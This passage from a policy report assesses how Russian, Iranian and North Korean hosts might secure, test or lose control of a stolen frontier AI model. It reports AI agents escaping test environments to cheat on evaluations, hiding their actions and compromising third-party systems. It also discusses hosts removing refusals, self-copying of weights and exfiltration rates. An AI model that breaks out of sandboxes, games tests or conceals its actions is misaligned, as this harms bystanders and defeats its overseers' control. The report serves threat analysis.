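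| Model | Malicious uses | Leaks of sensitive information | Local topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.4% | 1.1% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.9% | 3.3% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 7.5% | 4.5% | 32.5% |
| YandexGPT | 17.0% | 8.6% | 4.9% |

YandexGPT was the most careful of these models on local topics but the least careful with malicious requests. It still had the best overall safety score of the twelve in Russian, at 93.6 per cent. In English it scored 80.3 per cent, the worst of the twelve, so someone seeking help with a crime would have had a better chance in English than in Russian.

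These results are from early 2025, and Yandex now builds Alice on Alibaba's weights, so its current models may behave differently. The study did not include GigaChat. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with human reviewers about 91 per cent of the time in Russian. Its errors could explain small differences, but not the gap between 1.4 and 17 per cent.

Both studies suggest that much of the Russian models' caution comes from separate filters. Noels and colleagues found that the two Russian models gave identical canned replies to different questions, as a filter would. Goloburda and colleagues found that YandexGPT often answered "I don't know" in Russian even when the question was in Kazakh. Developers can put such a filter around any model, so Sber or Yandex could quickly make a stolen one avoid the subject of Crimea. That filter would not stop an agent from attacking a hospital's computers.

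### Russia's AI law checks values, not dangerous abilities

Russia's first federal AI law took effect on 1 September 2026 and covers models with at least one billion parameters. Atlantic Council says stricter rules for "sovereign" and "national" models follow in March 2027. To earn either label, a developer must run the model and store its data in Russian-owned data centres inside Russia. The model must also pass a government check that it complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The law doesn't list forbidden questions, so cautious developers may block more than they have to. In April, Alexander Shoitov, a deputy minister whose department drafted the law, called for censoring both users' questions and models' answers.

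Natalya Kasperskaya, the InfoWatch president who complained about Sber and Yandex's monopoly, also criticised the bill for "fundamentally ignoring security issues". According to bne IntelliNews, she said it had no safeguards for the trustworthiness or security of AI and almost no protection for people when machines make decisions about their rights. InfoWatch sells software that prevents data leaks, so she would gain from stricter rules. But her main point appears to be right, since neither bne IntelliNews nor the Atlantic Council describes any requirement to test a model for dangerous abilities, and even labelling AI-generated content is voluntary.

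Russia does have some rules on AI security, though, so she would be wrong if she meant that it had none. FSTEC, the agency that regulates technical security, has added AI to its database of threats. Organisations with a legal duty to protect their information systems must now use that database, according to www1.ru (2025). Shoitov's May 2025 slides on AI security describe a pilot scheme in Tatarstan, Novosibirsk and Sakhalin. Regional governments submit AI systems, including a generative model called GosPrompt, to a consortium of security researchers, who test them and recommend fixes.

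This is the closest Russian equivalent to AISI's work, but it has a different purpose. The Russian word *bezopasnost* means both "safety" and "security", and most of the attacks on Shoitov's slides are things an outsider might do to a model, such as corrupting its training data. The consortium could presumably learn to test what a model might do to others, but it would first have to be allowed access to the model.

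A secret host such as the GRU would avoid even the values check, since it would be unlikely to apply for a certificate. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence*, a hostile account of the law, notes that the government can reserve sensitive state and banking systems for sovereign models, which might keep a stolen model out of an ordinary ministry.

### Refusals get in the way of spying

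The clearest evidence of how an intelligence service's contractors treat safeguards comes from CopyCop, the GRU-funded fake-news network in Moscow. Recorded Future found that the network ran "uncensored versions" of its model, even though the standard version was also free. Its operators evidently saw refusals as an obstacle and accepted worse writing to avoid them.

That was a propaganda contractor with a small model, and a GRU laboratory might be more careful with a powerful one. But its officers would have the same reason to object to refusals, because they would want a stolen model to do the work they stole it for. Claude's refusals had already hindered a pro-Russian propagandist and Iranian security bodies.

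A host could remove a model's refusals and still control what it does. The suspected SVR hackers who used Claude chose the targets and reviewed the results themselves. In the SolarWinds hack, the SVR ignored most of the organisations it could have entered, probably because a quieter operation lasts longer. A stolen model that attacked targets without being told to would threaten that kind of operation, so the SVR has a selfish reason to watch its AI agents closely.

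The GRU's record is less reassuring. Sandworm's NotPetya malware spread far beyond Ukraine, and the LAMEHUG malware ran commands generated by a model on victims' computers without human approval. The risk was small because LAMEHUG's requests to the model were narrow and written in advance. But a unit that already works this way might be quick to let a much stronger model run commands without approval too.

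All these services would test a stolen model for hacking ability, because that is what they would want it for. They would be less likely to test for deception or disobedience, because those tests take longer and bring no immediate benefit. Even after testing its model, an intelligence service could therefore have little idea whether it would stop when told to.

### Iran and North Korea

It is unknown whether the IRGC or the RGB has any procedure for testing an AI model for danger. The available evidence covers what their governments want from AI and how their hackers have used it.

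Filterwatch's *Control Over Innovation* describes Iranian policy papers, including a National AI Document and a plan for transforming the judiciary, that aim to make Iran a leading country in AI. It argues that this ambition has turned towards surveillance. A government that uses AI to watch its citizens may well restrict who can use a powerful model, but it has no obvious reason to make the model refuse requests from its own police. On Haftkhan, an Iranian platform for finding weaknesses in language models, some Iranians are learning a skill needed for red-teaming, but there is no sign that they work with the IRGC.

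The RGB's hackers have installed small models on their own servers, but the logs don't show how they supervise the models. North Korea punishes people for possessing foreign films, so it would presumably see a model that can discuss any foreign subject as a danger to its own officials. It would probably keep the model in a locked room in Pyongyang and let only a few people use it. Those limits would be much harder to enforce in a rented office in China, where the hackers might be under pressure to bring in money.

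### Would fear of losing control make a host careful?

The best reason to expect caution is that these governments dislike anything they can't control. In his slides, Shoitov, a senior official, lists fears that AI will make decisions nobody can explain, that its use will get out of hand, that it will change without outside supervision, and that control of critical infrastructure will be lost. These are recognisably the same worries that Western safety researchers have.

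Any counter-intelligence officer would also be suspicious of a stolen American model. The developer might have trained it to behave differently if stolen, or the theft might be a trap. Shoitov claims in his slides that errors in 0.001 per cent of the training data can corrupt a model's results, so Russian officials already worry about hidden tampering. A host with that fear would test the model before trusting it and keep it away from important systems. The host would be testing for American sabotage, but might find other dangerous behaviour too.

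Companies also have customers to protect. Sber would lose money and trust if an agent mistakenly emptied a customer's bank account, and Yandex would face complaints from the public and politicians like Medvedev. Both would probably tightly restrict what a strong model could do in anything they sold.

However, a government that tightly controls its people may not control its AI systems as well. Vetting would restrict who could use the model, but the officers it approved would be the ones with orders to carry out attacks. Keeping the model on an isolated network would help a lot if analysts only used it to read documents. But the SVR, the RGB and the GRU's hackers would gain most from using it to break into foreign networks, which gives them their strongest motive to steal one. That use is also the hardest to contain, because the model's agents would need internet access.

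Haste would further discourage safety testing. If a released model stayed better at hacking than free ones for only three or four months after installation, two months of testing would use up at least half of that time. During a war, a commander might decide that waiting was riskier than using a model that might misbehave. Secrecy would also keep the host from asking outside experts for help, and an engineer who found a problem might be reluctant to report it to a general who had been promised results.

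Fear of losing control would probably lead these hosts to limit access strictly and run some checks for sabotage. It is much less likely to lead them to preserve the model's refusals or patiently test how it behaves as an agent. Sber is the most likely exception, if it used the model for its own business and not for an intelligence service.

### The developers' agents escaped too

Developers that follow good practice have also lost control of their models. In July 2026, OpenAI said that two models had hacked their way out of a test environment with no internet access and then into the AI company Hugging Face. The models did this to cheat on an evaluation, according to *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). In a fuller report in August, OpenAI said that agents had broken into its own systems during internal tests, worked with other agents,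 and in some cases tried to hide what they had done (*OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI*, Insurance Journal, 2026).

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 runs of its hacking evaluations. Anthropic found that three of its models had compromised real systems at three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models were meant to attack practice targets, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

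Anthropic later found a fourth case. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Opus 4.6 disabled its own practice target and tried to abandon the exercise, but a flaw in the set-up prevented it. It then found a route to the internet and got into a third party's system. The model was running without the safety layers that Anthropic normally adds to its products. A host with stolen weights would always run the model without those layers unless it built its own.

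Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. The single Russian-made server described earlier could run 67 agents at once. If each did one task a day, they would complete about 24,000 tasks a year. At that rate, there would be one such incident about every two years. The rate could be much higher for a hacking unit, because most of Anthropic's runs presumably had no route to the internet.

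These cases don't show that the American companies are more careless than Sber or Yandex. The American companies run stronger models in far more tests, and outsiders know about the failures because the companies published them. If a GigaChat agent had done something similar, Sber might not have told anyone. The cases do show how much work it takes to catch such behaviour. Repeating 141,000 hour-long runs would fully occupy the same server for almost three months. A host could learn a good deal from far fewer tests, but it would still have to take the server away from people waiting to use it.

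A secret host could read the American reports and copy the precautions. If its agent attacked the wrong organisation, the host could not warn anyone without admitting to the theft, and the victim would probably assume that the attack was deliberate.

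## Could they keep the model from leaking or spreading?

A host could lose control of a stolen model if somebody stole the weights again, or if the host's own AI agents did damage far beyond their target. A second theft is more likely at Sber, Yandex and the Iranian institutions, while damage beyond the target is more likely at the GRU, and also at the RGB if it keeps the model in Pyongyang. The best evidence comes from four leaks and two computer worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine). None of them involved a large AI model, so these judgements are fairly rough.

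### Four leaks

An insider apparently stole Yandex's source code. Security Affairs reports that in January 2023 someone posted 44.7 GB of it on a criminal forum and claimed to have taken the files in July 2022. TechRadar's *Yandex denies it was hacked, says rogue employee to blame for breach* quotes the company as saying that its security service had found the code in the public domain. If so, Yandex may have learned of the theft six months late. Yandex (2023) called the code outdated and said it had found no evidence of harm to users' personal data. It also admitted a failure of management and oversight, though it was referring to bad practices that the code revealed, such as storing business partners' contact details in it, and not to the theft.

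According to zabuqasem's *Yandex Services Source Code Leak*, the files covered nearly every major Yandex service, including the assistant Alice, but contained no trained models. This is only mildly reassuring because trained models are large files that companies seldom keep in a code repository, so the thief may never have had access to one.

An anonymous whistleblower with a political motive leaked the Vulkan files. Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the whistleblower told a German newspaper that the GRU and the FSB were hiding behind NTC Vulkan, the Moscow contractor. The source handed over more than 5,000 pages dating from 2016 to 2021, according to Silicon UK's *Leaked Vulkan Files Reveal Kremlin’s Cyberwarfare Tactics*, and journalists published their findings in March 2023. The German outlet paper trail media, which led the investigation with Der Spiegel, linked the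 company to both Sandworm and Cozy Bear in its *Vulkan Files*, so the leak is relevant to the SVR as well as the GRU.

*‘Vulkan files’ leak reveals Putin’s global and domestic cyberwarfare tactics* (Dissent, 2023) quotes a Guardian report that called such leaks from Moscow "extremely rare". They look less rare now that journalists have also exposed Unit 29155's hackers and the secret faculty that trains GRU officers.

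The third leak is the hardest to interpret. Around 10 June 2025, two hackers, Saber and cyb0rg, copied files from a spy's workstation and rented server, and in August they published 8.9 GB of them. In *APT Down* (2025), an article in the hacker magazine Phrack, they attributed the machines to North Korea's Kimsuky group. The spy had kept working passwords in a Word document. The hackers got into a virtual machine, a simulated computer often used to isolate risky work, but this one could read the real computer's drive.

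However, the spy may not have been North Korean. AhnLab's *Larva-25010* concludes that the operator spoke Chinese and no Korean but had collaborated with Kimsuky. The Diplomat's *China Hacked South Korea's Government, But Was It Really North Korea?* (2025) quotes Michael Barnhart, who has long tracked North Korean hackers, as saying that the malware did not match Kimsuky's. The leak is therefore weak evidence about the RGB's security. The logs that Genians analysed in 2026 are better evidence because they came from servers that Kimsuky used. But those servers had to be reachable from the internet to control malware, and a machine holding a model would not have to be.

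In the disputed case, an attack program on the workstation came with instructions to contact its developers if it failed. Saber and cyb0rg took this as a possible sign that Chinese and North Korean state hackers share code and support. Partners who are used to sharing tools might expect a stolen frontier model to be shared too.

In October 2025, internal files from an IRGC hacking unit, known to researchers as Charming Kitten or APT35, appeared on GitHub. CloudSEK counted more than 100 documents in Persian and judged the leak credible. DomainTools' *The APT35 Dump Episode 4* (2025) describes a spreadsheet with more than 80 email addresses and their passwords in plain text. The unit also left live servers and working passwords accessible for weeks after the leak. It did take some care over security, since DomainTools also found a log of who had entered and left its building.

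Nobody has publicly established who leaked the Iranian files. A disgruntled employee, a foreign spy service or an Iranian rival could have been responsible. Iran International's *Charming Kitten exposed* reviewed the identities of about 60 agents, who worked at six sites or remotely, and found that many had recruited relatives. Recorded Future (2020) found that crises in Iran's intelligence services had encouraged leaks, and that rivalry between them had allegedly led to sabotage. Recorded Future (2024) describes leaks before the 2025 case that exposed several of the IRGC's cyber contractors.

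### Weights are harder to carry off than documents

These leaks were tiny compared with a frontier model. The table shows how long each file would take to send over a 100-megabit-per-second line. GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, for example, is 702 GB, or about 5.6 trillion bits, and would take 15.6 hours.

| Files | Size | Time at 100 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed Kimsuky workstation and server | 8.9 GB | 12 minutes |
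| Yandex source code | 44.7 GB | 1 hour |
| GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, one byte per parameter | 702 GB | 15.6 hours |
| Assumed frontier model, compressed | 1,500 GB | 33 hours |
| Assumed frontier model, one byte per parameter | 3,000 GB | 67 hours |

A thief also needs nearly all of a model's weights to run it, whereas a tenth of the Vulkan files would still have been enough for a newspaper story. An alert defender could therefore stop the transfer after a day and lose very little.

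The extra hours help only if somebody is watching for transfers. Yandex seems to have missed a one-hour transfer for six months, and it might have missed a longer one too. A patient thief could also send the compressed model over four weeks at five megabits a second, about the rate of one high-definition video stream. Charming Kitten took more than 74 GB from a single victim, according to CloudSEK, which shows that hackers can remove large amounts of data from an organisation that isn't watching.

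A host could make the model much harder to steal by limiting how fast data can leave the machine. At about five bytes per token, a server producing 5,000 tokens a second sends out only 0.2 megabits of text a second. The host could therefore cap the outgoing line at one megabit a second without slowing anyone's work. At that speed, the compressed model would take four and a half months to steal. Hacking agents could still work under this cap, because their commands are short and the files they steal could go to a different computer. The equipment is cheap, and any of these hosts could install it. But a unit careless enough to keep its passwords in a spreadsheet might not install it, or might remove the cap the first time it caused trouble.

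The cap would not stop an insider from copying the compressed weights to a pocket-sized drive, which would take 50 minutes at 500 megabytes a second. To prevent that, the host would have to lock the server room, disable the ports, and make sure that no engineer worked there alone. It would also have to protect every backup from theft. An Iranian host would be foolish to go without backups after the air strike on Sharif University.

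The leaker's motive would also affect what got out. A whistleblower like the one at Vulkan wants to expose wrongdoing, and a few emails or a photograph of the screen would be enough to prove that the host had a stolen American model. This would embarrass the host without giving anyone else the weights. Somebody who took the weights would more likely be a foreign spy or an engineer hoping to sell them. Another state might pay a lot for a copy, so one badly paid engineer could be a serious risk. The buyer would get whatever version the host was using, perhaps with its refusals already removed.

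### NotPetya and WannaCry

Russia's military intelligence released the NotPetya malware on 27 June 2017. Its hackers hid the malware in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and from there it spread by itself, using a flaw in Windows and passwords it collected. NotPetya looked like ransomware, which encrypts files and demands money to restore them, but its victims had no way to recover their files. *Remarks By Assistant Attorney General For National Security John C. Demers* says the hackers designed it to spread indiscriminately and calls its worldwide spread "entirely foreseeable".

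The damage reached hospitals in Pennsylvania, where the Heritage Valley health system lost its most important computer systems for about a week and its administrative ones for almost a month, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*. A FedEx subsidiary, an American drug maker and Heritage Valley together lost nearly $1 billion. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million, according to Fortune (2018), and CyberScoop cites estimates of up to $10 billion in losses worldwide.

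Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites the security company ESET as finding that 80 per cent of NotPetya's damage was in Ukraine. That figure probably counts infected computers rather than financial losses, because the largest known losses fell on companies elsewhere. Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers of Sandworm (Unit 74455), but no court has tried them. Russia denied responsibility and, as Fortune notes, pointed out that Russian computers were infected too. The GRU was very likely responsible, and if so, its malware spread to its own country.

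WannaCry had begun to spread through the same Windows flaw six weeks earlier, on 12 May 2017. It encrypted people's files and demanded a few hundred dollars in Bitcoin. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments, and the government later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide cost run as high as $4 billion.

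The US government publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017. In September 2018, US prosecutors charged Park Jin Hyok, a programmer they linked to a front company for North Korean military intelligence. North Korea denied involvement. The attackers collected only about $140,000 in ransom, and a British researcher halted most of the spread within hours by registering a web address that the program checked before running. WannaCry looks more like a blunder than NotPetya does, and the attackers may have released it before it was ready.

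Both worms used attack code that almost certainly came from the US National Security Agency. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the code in April 2017, and within eleven weeks both North Korean and Russian hackers had used it. Even a rich and secretive agency can lose one of its best tools. But the code was small enough to email, which made it much easier to steal than a frontier model would be.

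### How far do the worms predict what an AI agent would do?

NotPetya and WannaCry show that the GRU and North Korea's hackers were willing to release malware that would hurt bystanders, but not that either would be careless with an asset it prized. A worm costs little to make and is useless until it is released, whereas a stolen frontier model is valuable only while the host controls it.

Both cases also predate modern AI agents. Once the NotPetya worm was loose, it needed no contact with the GRU, but a frontier model can't spread through ordinary office computers, because even a compressed copy would need more than a dozen modern accelerators to be useful. Its agents send their commands from the host's machine, so the host can stop them by switching that machine off.

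Switching off the machine would not undo damage the agents had already done or stop malware they had written and released. An agent with internet access might also try to copy the weights to a rented server. This would take as long as any other theft of the weights, and a limit on outgoing data would slow it just as much. Self-copying is more speculative than the other dangers, because OpenAI's escaped agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to copy themselves.

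The volume of work would make close supervision difficult. If a Russian server ran 67 agents and each issued one command a minute, they would issue about 96,000 commands a day. Spending ten seconds checking each one would take 268 hours, so the unit would need 34 people working eight-hour shifts. It would have to let most commands through and review only the dangerous ones, which would require software that can identify them.

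A strong model could also reduce harm to bystanders. WannaCry attacked any vulnerable computer it could reach, while an AI agent could first read a few documents to work out whether it was in a Ukrainian ministry or a Pennsylvania hospital. An intelligence service that wanted precise attacks could therefore carry them out with less effort than in 2017. The SVR probably would want precision, given how selective it was in the SolarWinds hack. Sandworm's record gives less reason to expect such restraint.

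### Large companies and small units

A large company has more people who might leak a model, but also more people whose job is to notice. The risk depends on how many of them can access the weights. If each person with access had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the file each year, a closed unit of twelve would face an annual risk of about 1 per cent, while a company that gave access to 200 engineers would face 18 per cent. The one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess, but the comparison shows why Sber would be wise to give only a small team access to the file, even if thousands of employees used the model's answers.

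A small unit is also easier to hide, though it may have nobody who specialises in defence. Charming Kitten's servers stayed open for weeks after the leak, probably because nobody was responsible for closing them. If the work allows it, an isolated network would protect a small unit from most outside attackers, but not from one of its own members.

The next table shows which failure is more likely at each host. The evidence ratings are judgements, and they apply to that comparison, not to how likely either failure is.

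| Host | Likelier failure | Main reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sber | Second theft | Many skilled staff, some of whom emigrate, and little reason to attack anyone | Fair |
| Yandex | Second theft | An insider apparently took its source code | Fair |
| GRU | Damage beyond the target | Sandworm released NotPetya | Fair |
| SVR | Second theft, by a small margin | Selective operations, but reliance on contractors | Weak |
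| Russian state laboratories | Second theft | Several groups may share the machines | Weak |
| IRGC | Second theft | Repeated leaks and rivalry between services | Fair |
| Iranian universities | Second theft | Open campuses and little reason to attack anyone | Weak |
| RGB in Pyongyang | Damage beyond the target | WannaCry, and few outsiders who could reach the machine | Weak |
| RGB abroad | Second theft | A cloud company or the local security service could get at the disks | Fair |

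Sber could probably protect the weights best if it combined a small closed team with the bank's existing security staff. Yandex could do the same, and it has had several years to learn from the loss of its code. Both would struggle more if an intelligence service insisted on its own copy, because they could not control who had access to it.

Whether the GRU could contain the model depends on which unit has it. If analysts at Era used it only to read documents on a closed network, a second theft would be a greater danger than the model spreading, especially if borrowed engineers had set up the machine. Sandworm would be more likely to cause damage beyond its target. The SVR's operators seem careful enough to avoid most accidents of that kind, but they could still depend on a contractor like Vulkan that might leak the model.

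For the IRGC, the greatest danger is probably theft by a foreign intelligence service or a rival inside Iran. Its hackers also attack foreign companies and could easily do more damage than they intended, but most of their known work with AI has involved espionage, surveillance and propaganda. If the IRGC shared the model with universities, a second copy on a campus would be much harder to protect than a single machine that universities paid to use.

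The RGB could protect the weights well in Pyongyang, where few people have internet access and the state can punish an engineer's whole family. Protection would be much weaker on the rented machines or in the office in China where the RGB would probably start.
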